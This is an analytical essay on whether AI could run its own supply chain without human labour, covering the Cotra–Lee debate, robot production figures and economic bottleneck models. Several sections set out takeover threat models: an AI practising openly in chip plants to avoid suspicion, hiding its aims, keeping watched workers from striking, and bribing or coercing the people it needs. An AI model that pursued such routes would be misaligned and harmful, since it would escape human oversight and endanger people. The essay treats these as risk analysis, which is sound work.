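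Chip plants depend on mines. Much of the very pure quartz that the industry needs to make silicon comes from around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene flooded the town in September 2024 and stopped the mining, and people had to repair roads and power lines before mining could return to normal. Ships, ports and lorries connect all these places, and they also need fuel and maintenance.

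Cotra's definition also requires the AI systems to keep growing until they approach physical limits. They would therefore have to find new materials when old ones ran short, cope with their own pollution and protect themselves against solar storms. She expects this to require science well beyond what humans know.

### How soon the power would fail

Contributors to an online forum have argued about how long an AI would have electricity if everybody died. One expected grids to collapse within days and generators to break down within weeks or months. Another replied that hydroelectric and nuclear plants could run by themselves for weeks or months.

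The shorter estimate is more plausible for a whole grid, because a grid can fail long before its machines wear out. On 28 April 2025 the power system of Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds, even though all its staff were at work. Engineers had restored nearly all of it by the next morning. Without people or capable robots, a collapse like that would be permanent. Most data centres have backup generators, but usually only enough fuel to run them for a few days.

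One contributor tried to avoid the problem by imagining an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip connected to a solar panel. The AI controls two robots, which scavenge more chips and panels from empty houses and build more robots from spare parts. Solar panels can last 30 years and unused chips can last decades, so the AI has plenty of time to learn to make new ones. It could also print chips by a slow, simple method that no company would find profitable. The person who had predicted a quick collapse then agreed that an AI off the grid could rebuild, "painfully and slowly".

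How long an AI would need human labour depends heavily on how much computing power it needs to run. One of today's best AI chips draws about a kilowatt, which would take a dozen or more rooftop solar panels to supply, allowing for nights and clouds, and the strongest models run on many chips. Another contributor, imagining being uploaded into a computer with control of 10,000 robots, thought it would be hard to survive for more than a few years. But if a future model ran on one chip, losing the power grid would not shut it down.

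### Killing people and ruling them

AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone before it could maintain itself would probably end its own existence. This is a reply to Yudkowsky's scenario in which everybody on Earth falls dead in the same second. The AI might work out how to run everything afterwards, but its survival would depend on skills it had never tried. If it practised first, by making chips or running a power grid, people could notice that more easily than they could notice it lying about its aims.

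AI Impacts acknowledges that this would not deter an AI without long-term goals, since some human killers also choose to die with their victims. The claim about practice has a bigger weakness. If Cotra is right that companies will pay to have AI run chip plants, an AI could practise openly for years without raising suspicion.

In 2025, a RAND team studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who also led RAND's paper on robots, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction through disease or climate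 change, though causing it either way would be immensely difficult.

By their analysis, an AI would need four things to succeed:

1. the aim of causing extinction;
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked any one of these four would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build one with all of them, perhaps by accident. The fourth requirement, which is close to Cotra's milestone, matters because the AI would still have to hunt for survivors after society had collapsed. An AI that broke down at that stage could already have killed most people, but RAND's team left that outcome out because they were studying only complete extinction.

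In a reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that loss of control would come first. An AI already in control, it says, would have no reason to hurry and could keep people working for it while it built their replacements. Cotra likewise thinks AI systems might take and keep power while still relying on humans for important physical tasks.

Kings held power even though they depended on other people to grow their food. Workers can use a ruler's dependence against him, but only if enough of them stop work together. Polish shipyard workers did so in 1980 and won the right to an independent trade union. The government imposed martial law the following year and later banned the union, although it still needed workers to build ships. An AI that could watch its workers closely and deal with each of them separately might prevent strikes more easily than the Polish government did.

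### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee debated the timing of self-sufficient AI in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never arrives at 10% or 20%.

Lee bases this mainly on robots he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no technical breakthrough. Lee suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profit margins held them back. He also notes that Waymo has working driverless cars but will still need years to replace most taxis.

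These are good examples of how slowly physical products spread when customers have cheap alternatives. A student who wants lunch, for instance, can walk to a café. The examples may be less relevant to chip plants, because AI companies already want more chips than the industry can make and would pay a great deal for faster production.

### Brains or hands

Lee says that self-sufficient AI would need humanoid robots, and that no existing robots are close to good enough. Cotra replies that companies already make humanoids by the thousand, so the important question is why they are not very useful. She suspects their software more than their hardware. If she is right, better software could make existing robots much more capable, just as it did for driverless cars.

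The best recent evidence for her view comes from the Californian company Figure. In September 2026 its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never been in before. Better training alone made a large difference. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour.

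Lee emphasises human hands, which have a great many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the case in more detail in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He writes that most robot hands in use still have two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

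Brooks also doubts that robots can learn dexterity by watching videos of people, as Figure and Tesla hope, because a video doesn't record what the hand feels. Machine learning succeeded with speech partly because telephone engineers had already worked out which features of the sound a listener needs. He sees no comparable knowledge about touch. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match human workers within decades. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but he has also spent more than thirty years building humanoids.

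His essay suggests caution about Figure's result. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that folding towels needs no sense of touch and little precision, since a robot can pinch the cloth and see whether it has a grip. Holson suggests testing robots on harder tasks that any eight-year-old could do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off their own hands. Figure therefore showed that training matters a great deal in tasks that demand little of a robot's hands. Tesla's managers also consider the hand the hardest part of their Optimus robot, according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026).

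Robots might not need hands as good as a person's, however. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the argument that other sensors could make up for a poor sense of touch, just as laser sensors help make up for driverless cars' poorer vision. Lee himself said that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

### How many robots

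Lee estimates that it would take ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable humanoids. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. If output grows by the same factor *g* every year, then:

total after *n* years = first year's output × (*g*ⁿ − 1) ÷ (*g* − 1)

The table shows how long it would take to make 100 million robots:

| First year's output | Output doubles every year | Output triples every year |
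|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13.3 years | 9.0 years |
| 50,000 | 11.0 years | 7.5 years |

Reaching a billion would take about three more years of doubling, or two more of tripling. Cotra and Lee therefore disagree more about whether the growth has begun than about its speed. Cotra counts today's humanoids as the start of the trend, while Lee is waiting for a robot that can do what a person does, which his median of fifty years implies is decades away.

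Production has grown faster than the table assumes. The consultancy Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports a count of nearly 25,000 for the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 and expects more than 50,000 for the whole year. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that a Chinese industry body claims over 40,000 for China alone in the same six months. The counts may differ because there is no agreed definition of a humanoid.

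The research firm Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and half a million in 2030, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). At that growth rate, about 70% a year, it would take about 13 years to make 100 million, though growth this fast seldom lasts.

Elon Musk is much more optimistic. Tesla began making Optimus on a production line in October 2026, and Musk wants to build 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). That would be about a million a year, some twenty times Counterpoint's forecast for the whole world in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains As Tesla Cuts Full-Year Capex Guidance* (2026) quotes him as saying it will take "probably at least a year, maybe a little longer". His record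 on production targets is poor. In January 2025 he promised 10,000 robots that year, but a year later he reported several hundred, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026).

### What the robots do

Most humanoid robots do not yet do the kind of work that would keep an AI running. According to Counterpoint Research, over 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research or producing training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%, but "commercial" could include entertainment, such as dancing at a shop opening.

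Much of the demand may also come from the Chinese state. State-owned companies placed many of the orders in China in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and the government warned of a possible bubble.

Humanoid robots can already do some single factory jobs well. One completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial at an electronics manufacturer, its maker told Xinhua. Another cut screw threads in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds each, where a worker had taken about 18. But humanoids still cannot run an entire production process without people, according to the manager of a company that makes garment robots, quoted in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026).

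Other robots are slower than the workers they would replace. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech says its Walker S2 is 30% to 50% as productive as a human, and is aiming for 80% by 2027. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that a person has to change the robot's hands when it switches tasks. For self-sufficiency, this matters more than the robot's speed, because an AI could make up for slow robots by using more of them but would still need people to change their hands.

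### Wear and repair

The table of robot numbers also assumes that no robot ever breaks. Lee considers durability a huge problem, because a human body can work for decades and heals when cut, whereas a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs within days. His example is a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out.

If 100 million robots each broke down once a week, they would need 5.2 billion repairs a year. No company would buy such robots, but they might be good enough for an AI with no alternative, provided they could repair one another. If each repair took another robot ten hours, repairs would use only about 6% of the time of a fleet that worked day and night. But if every repair required a new elbow motor, the AI would have to make 5.2 billion motors a year. Robots that lasted five years would be far easier to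 sustain, since the AI would have to replace only 20 million a year.

Lee's objection is stronger against Cotra's date than against the possibility of AI doing without human labour. Companies pay for robots long before any AI needs them to survive, and they won't buy millions of machines that cost more to maintain than workers cost to employ.

### What chip workers know

Lee also doubts that AI would have all the knowledge it needed. He imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because so much of the knowledge is tacit. In Taiwan, thousands of people each know something specific, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from developing a particular fault.

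Cotra replies that chip companies would profit from automating these jobs, so they would train AI systems to do them while the experts were still there. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Cotra's first reply depends on how much companies would gain. Lee asked whether a plant without people would make chips much faster, and suspected that companies had already automated most of the routine work. Cotra answered that the larger gain would come from building more plants, because the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is not expanding quickly enough to meet the demand she expects. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but wondered whether the main obstacle to building them was that experts' knowledge is so hard to pass on.

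TSMC's first large plant in Arizona gives some support to both of them. In 2023 the company postponed production by a year because it could not find enough skilled workers locally, and it brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. The plant started production soon after and now makes advanced chips. A lack of tacit knowledge delayed the plant, but the company overcame this in a few years because it could send people who had that knowledge. An AI would be in a similar position if it had worked beside those technicians, and in a much worse one if they had died before it learned from them.

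### The last one percent

Even if AI could run the chip plants, Lee thinks it would still need people for odd jobs in hard-to-reach places. He mentions miners, loggers, and technicians who climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. A robot might do 99% of a job, but somebody has to be on site for the rest, so an AI that needs a material from a mine in Chile needs a person there.

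Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn many of these jobs at about the same time. Programmers once wrote separate software for chess and arithmetic, but language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions together because companies trained them on a wide range of text. She thinks physical skills will follow the same pattern. The comparison is reasonable, but the text already existed, whereas companies have to collect most of the data for physical work themselves.

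Cotra then asked when an AI could get by with unskilled people who follow its instructions through earpieces. Lee thought this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people altogether. Cotra suggested that a few thousand such people might be enough if millions of robots did everything else. Lee disagreed and guessed tens of millions, though he was unsure whether the true figure was lower or higher.

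The two sides disagree here mostly about where the remaining jobs would be. A few thousand people would be plenty if those jobs were all in a few factories, but too few to staff every mine, port and stretch of cable. An AI preparing to manage with fewer people could close most of those sites and rely on stockpiles, but it would then grow more slowly.

### A route without robots

Both considered whether living things might be a better model for robots than steel and plastic. Lee fears that they might be the only model. Aircraft outperform birds in some ways, but nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Human hands may have a similar advantage because they are made of cells that repair themselves. If ordinary engineering cannot match this, inventing an alternative might take decades.

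Cotra sees the same possibility as a reason to expect self-sufficiency sooner. A superintelligence might skip humanoid robots and direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee would not rule it out either, but he and Cotra disagree about how quickly systems far more intelligent than people could discover radically new technology. That depends on how much experimentation the work would need, and the evidence from protein design suggests it would need a lot.

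### From adequacy to supremacy

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the end of human labour into three stages. AI reaches "adequacy" in an industry when it can produce any output there without people. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow the industry more than removing the people. It reaches "supremacy" when the industry would produce more without people, as is already the case in chess.

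Farming has not reached even the first. Cotra says harvests would probably fall by well over 90% without machinery, but would fall by 100% without people. Machines can therefore contribute a great deal and still depend on human labour.

Cotra applies the stages to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI. She expects adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data. Reaching the same stages in production would then "mainly" require putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Lee would probably object to "mainly", because he thinks putting machines in enough places is the slow part.

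Production supremacy requires much more than self-sufficiency. Cotra believes that by the time AI reaches production supremacy, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to. Before that, AI might go through a period when it could survive without people but would produce much less without them. During that period, a hostile AI that cared about output would have a reason to keep people alive, but not to let them govern themselves.

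### What would change their minds

Cotra would watch how quickly robot hands improve and how many humanoids companies make. She would also want to know whether $100 million would buy an excellent robot hand, since that would show whether engineers don't know how to build one or just have no profitable reason to. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next two or three years, she would push back her forecast for the robot route.

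Lee calls humanoid robots a "canary in the coal mine" and would watch their number, their abilities, and especially their cost and how easily owners can repair them. If companies mostly buy specialised machines and hire people to do the remaining 1% of the work, he will conclude that AI still cannot do without humans. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest to him that he was wrong.

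That rise has begun, and by Lee's standard it is evidence for Cotra. But Lee meant cheap, reliable machines that take over a growing share of ordinary jobs, whereas most of the humanoids shipped in 2026 are in laboratories or are used for performances or data collection. If the share of humanoids working in factories and warehouses keeps rising while total production multiplies, his estimate of fifty years will look much too long.

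Cotra most wants someone to map the whole AI supply chain and count the people it cannot run without. She guesses that the number is now in the tens of millions, and she would track how fast it falls. An AI that needed a million people would have to win over or coerce something like the workforce of a small country, while one that needed only a few hundred could bribe or threaten them individually.

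## Whether energy, chips and factories cap what cheap intelligence can do

An AI that needed no human workers would still need electricity, chips and factories, as would a company that left all its thinking to AI. Fukuyama and other sceptics conclude that these physical inputs will limit output however cheap thinking becomes. A standard formula in economics shows when that conclusion holds.

### The bottleneck argument as a formula

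Suppose that output Y comes from two inputs, cognitive work A and physical capital K, meaning machines, buildings, power stations and so on:

Y = [aA^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number a is the weight of cognitive work, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution:

σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)

When σ is below 1, a shortage of either input limits the value of the other, as with lorries and drivers. When σ is above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = A^a × K^(1 − a).)

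Take a = 0.5 and keep K at 1, so that output starts at 1. The table shows what happens to output when only cognitive work grows:

| σ | A = 10 | A = 100 | A = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |

With σ = 0.5, ten times as much thinking nearly doubles output, but a further thousandfold increase raises output by only about 10%. Whenever σ is below 1, output cannot exceed (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × K, which is 2K in this row.

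That ceiling rises with K. If people used the extra thinking to build ten times as much capital, output with σ = 0.5 and A = 100 would be about 18 instead of 2. The dispute is therefore over the size of σ and how quickly the extra thinking can increase K.

### Amodei's list of limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei considers the marginal returns to intelligence. Marginal returns are the extra output from one more unit of an input. An air force with too few planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei wants people to ask how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and guesses at what would limit them. His list includes slow experiments, missing data and chaotic systems, which the critics of thinkism also emphasise.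 It also includes physical laws, such as the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and limits that people impose through laws and habits. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and lifts.

He expects these limits to be strict at first. All except the physical laws would then loosen, as greater intelligence makes it possible to work around them. For example, better scientists might build a bigger accelerator, or find a test on cells that replaces a test on animals.

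Amodei rejects the idea of a world transformed within days, writing that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". This carries some weight because he runs a company that sells AI. But he sets robotics, manufacturing and energy aside to concentrate on areas such as health and poverty, so the essay is a better guide to research than to how fast factories could multiply.

### Weak links

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) think σ is low. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, they divide the economy into many tasks instead of two inputs, and set σ between the tasks at 0.3. Every task is then a weak link, because a shortage of any one of them holds back total output. Similarly, the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although nearly everything else on board was working.

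Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines did some tasks in unlimited quantities while the rest of the economy stayed as it was. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, GDP would be larger by a factor of:

[1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between software and other inputs is 0.3, unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 1%. At the same σ, an unlimited supply of all cognitive work would add about 19% if such work accounts for a third of GDP (the paper gives 18%). If σ were 0.75, that supply would more than triple GDP.

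This calculation also assumes that everyone who used to do the cognitive work stays idle. Many of them could move to the tasks that are still scarce, which would raise output further.

The history of computers is good evidence for a low elasticity of substitution (σ). Chips have become vastly more powerful since 2000, but computing has become so cheap that information technology's share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If σ were above 1, that share should have grown.

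Jones and Tonetti also rely on studies of how easily firms can replace workers with machines. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 such studies. The average elasticity of substitution was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 once they corrected for publication bias and two methodological problems.

That correction greatly changes the result in the two-input example, where a hundredfold increase in thinking multiplies output by about 7.5 if σ is 0.9 but raises it by only a third if σ is 0.3. The studies also describe how firms replaced workers with past machines, and AI that can run a robot may be a much closer substitute for a worker than a loom or a lathe was. Jones and Tonetti themselves point out that firms can automate more tasks over time, which makes machines and workers easier to swap than σ alone implies.

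### How fast weak links disappear

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that AI will likely be "the most transformative technology of the modern era". He and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation, so growth speeds up.

If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. In a faster simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (An infinite income means that the equations have stopped describing anything real, but it does indicate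 explosive growth.)

The simulations are preliminary, and some of the data behind them are weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how many tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic".

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in their model new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas in practice firms would direct research at whichever task was holding up the others, because the profits would be greatest there. This is a strong objection for tasks that research can make easier, such as assembling a transformer. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, expects automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine and, mainly for that reason, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

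The long-run result depends on whether some tasks can never be automated. Suppose people must always do 5% of tasks. With σ at 0.3, unlimited automation of the other 95% would raise output about 3.6 times, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people got better at their 5%. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people will likely keep doing for decades include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

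People want that work done, but an automated steelworks can run without kindergartens, so an economy that serves people may have weak links that a group of automated mines and factories would not. Another of their examples, rewiring an old building, is closer to the odd jobs that Lee expects AI to keep needing people for.

Weak links also give little protection against harm. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they delay the gains from AI but may make the risks arrive sooner, because damaging one link can disable the whole chain. Someone could use a superhuman AI programmer to attack the financial system long before AI had made most people much richer. The formula also measures total output rather than who controls it. An AI that took over existing factories would gain power even if the economy did not grow.

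### Substitution in AI research

Forecasts of very rapid technological progress tend to assume a higher σ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, uses σ = 1 for research and gives cognitive work 70% of the weight, because labour accounts for about 70% of American research spending. With these values, a hundredfold increase in cognitive work multiplies research effort by 25. With the same weights and σ = 0.3, it would multiply research effort by only 1.7.

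Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ between researchers and computing power in AI research itself. They looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, while computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per employee, the two inputs are easy to substitute for each other. They estimated σ at 2.58 using this approach.

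But the models were also growing, so a full-scale test of a new idea needed more computing power each year. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of such tests a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

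They had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and had to guess some of the inputs. They assumed that companies always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites another estimate, in which 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would have little effect on the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

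Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence on σ inconclusive and try to avoid relying on it. Instead, they estimate how much a one-point gain on an index of AI capability raises the productivity of AI research. They calculate that an increase of at least 15% would keep progress accelerating without more staff or chips. Their rough estimate of the current figure is 9%, and they think it has been rising.

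But AI companies can add chips, because better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, which are used to build better models. The world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, though they warn that shortages of power or capital could slow this growth. In the formula's terms, A is already increasing one kind of K, and the next question is whether it could increase all the other kinds too.

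### Factories that build factories

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, argue that it could. They expect physical growth to start later and be slower than growth in machine intelligence, because companies can copy a trained model at once but need years to make millions of robots. Their paper, which they call a rough research note, describes three stages.

It begins with AI directing human workers. Phones with cameras and microphones would let AI watch each job and give advice, much like the earpieces Lee and Cotra discussed. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double each worker's output and triple firms' productivity, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double output again. They round the total to a tenfold increase.

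This looks too high. Some firms are more productive because they have better machines, which advice cannot supply. The former office workers would also need tools, materials and somewhere to work. But even a much smaller gain would be valuable, and it would not require better robots.

In the next stage, robots replace the human workers and factories make more robots and more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed in two ways:

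1. American manufacturers use about $2 of buildings and equipment for each $1 of value they add in a year. If all that value went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
2. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do about $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories, and building them quickly, would raise the time to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour might bring it back down to about one.

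The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar give an initial doubling time of about a year in their main text, but conclude in an appendix that "a few years" is more likely. A stock that doubles every year grows about 1,000-fold in ten years, compared with about 10-fold if it doubles every three years.

They expect growth to accelerate as experience makes robots cheaper. In the final stage, tiny machines might double in number in days or weeks, as fruit flies and rats can. This stage is the most speculative part of the note and would require the kind of nanotechnology that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

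### A calculation from industrial accounts

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a later series of posts with a similar name, tests the one-year figure against more detailed data. It uses government tables that record what each of 398 American industries buys from the others, such as the ore and electricity that go into steel. The author adds how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself.

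The table shows how the doubling time changes as the assumptions become more realistic. Plants run around the clock throughout, as they might in a war:

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers that replace workers cost money | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need twice as much capital | 1.0 year |
| Goods and buildings take time to deliver | 1.2 years |
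| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

The calculation assumes that AI has automated all labour and that a capable robot body costs $30,000, whereas today's robots cost a few hundred thousand dollars at most. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as assumed, the figure would rise from 0.9 years to 1.5. The results depend more on how much people consume than on the price of robots.

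In such an economy, machinery would make up about 17% of output instead of today's 1%, and construction about 20% instead of 5%. Getting there takes time, and a later post in the series estimates that American energy production could double within about four years during the transition.

The author says that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation will not happen. Jones and Tonetti's model supports this reading, since its growth also becomes explosive once machines can do every task. Both sides could therefore accept the same economics and still disagree about whether machines will be able to do the last few percent of jobs.

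One reader asked who would buy all the products. If people are in charge, growth should slow when they have enough, because most people want only so many cars. Another reader answered that rival governments can always use more weapons. This answer makes sense, but it implies that the fastest growth is most likely when it would be most dangerous.

### Ores, supply chains and permits

Critics of these estimates often start with mining. Finding an ore deposit and confirming that it is worth mining usually takes more than a decade. Planning and permits then add nearly two years, and construction two or three more. Davidson argues that a three-year building time need not slow growth, because a company whose robots double every year can build eight times as many mines at once.

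That works if somebody has already found the deposits and is willing to build for demand three years ahead. Mining companies know of many deposits too poor to be profitable today, and higher prices would make some of them worth mining. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two or three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings. This would slow growth only slightly, because metal mining uses a small part of an economy's capital.

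Energy is a greater problem. Building enough capital with present methods to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil, and relying on coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. Nuclear power would raise the basic doubling time from 0.9 years to about 1.4, and solar panels and batteries would raise it to about 1.5. The solar figure assumes only four hours of storage. A reader said this was not nearly enough, and the author agreed.

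In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, some readers thought advanced chips would be the main bottleneck. The author replied that chip plants are only a small part of the capital an economy needs, but admitted that a larger industrial category in the data might hide a problem.

The readers have the better argument here. A shortage of an input can stop production even when that input is a small part of total costs. In 2021 carmakers failed to build millions of vehicles because they could not get chips, many of which cost only a few dollars. Industry-wide data cannot show whether ASML could double its output of chip-printing machines every year.

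Both growth calculations leave out the possibility that people will refuse to allow construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but it had the support of the Chinese authorities. In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage in industrial growth and could overtake a country that developed advanced AI first. If so, permits would slow some countries much more than others, and those that fell behind would face pressure to relax their rules.

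### American industry in the Second World War

The American war effort in the Second World War is the best historical test of rapid industrial growth. The economy grew by about 17% or more in each year from 1941 to 1943. Carmakers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942 and turned to tanks, engines and aircraft. The country produced about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and more than 90,000 in 1944.

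The United States also overcame a serious raw material shortage after Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off most of its natural rubber. It had made only a few thousand tons of synthetic rubber in 1941, but made more than 700,000 tons in 1944. Chemists already knew how to make it, so the government had to supply money, building materials and urgency.

Even so, total output took about six years to nearly double, whereas Davidson and Hadshar's robots would double in one. Much of the growth came from putting idle people and factories to work, since about one American worker in seven was unemployed in 1940. New plants also took time to reach their planned output. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 but did not reach its target of one bomber an hour until 1944. Robots would relieve the kind of labor shortage the country faced later in the war, but a new plant would still open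 without the experience that Willow Run had gained by 1944.

As the Hamiltonian Journal stresses, Roosevelt worked with private companies rather than nationalising Detroit's factories. But the government also paid for about two thirds of the new plants, rationed goods and banned the production of civilian cars. It could do this because the public accepted its authority in wartime. A company with a brilliant AI has no such authority, and would have to outbid everyone else for what it needed.

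### Chips, power and building sites

In November 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on data centres over eight years, although he expected its annualized revenue to be only just over $20 billion by the end of 2025. Investors and suppliers are committing resources on this scale because they expect AI to be profitable. But OpenAI's commitments depend on revenue it has not yet earned, so capital could run short before power or chips do.

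Electricity often takes longer to get than money. In 2024 the utility that serves northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, warned that big new sites might wait up to seven years for a connection. Some companies have avoided the queue by generating their own power. Elon Musk's xAI built the first stage of its Memphis data centre in 122 days that year and ran it partly on portable gas turbines. Residents and environmental lawyers protested that the turbines lacked air-pollution permits, and the county approved 15 of them in July 2025, long after xAI had begun using them. Local rules had less effect on xAI than Lee's arms factory example would suggest, but the comparison is limited because nobody suspected the company of building an army.

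Local politicians can also reject data centres. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre project after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. But the site lay just outside the city, and the developer soon returned with a design that did not need the city's water. A council's refusal may therefore change a project without stopping it, and a company that is turned away completely can look for a site in another state or country.

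The building boom's effect on the economy as a whole is harder to determine. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. That overstates the benefit, because much of the equipment came from abroad and imports do not add to GDP. Building a data centre also counts as output whether or not its AI makes anybody more productive, so the figure does not show which of Jones and Tonetti's simulations is more accurate.

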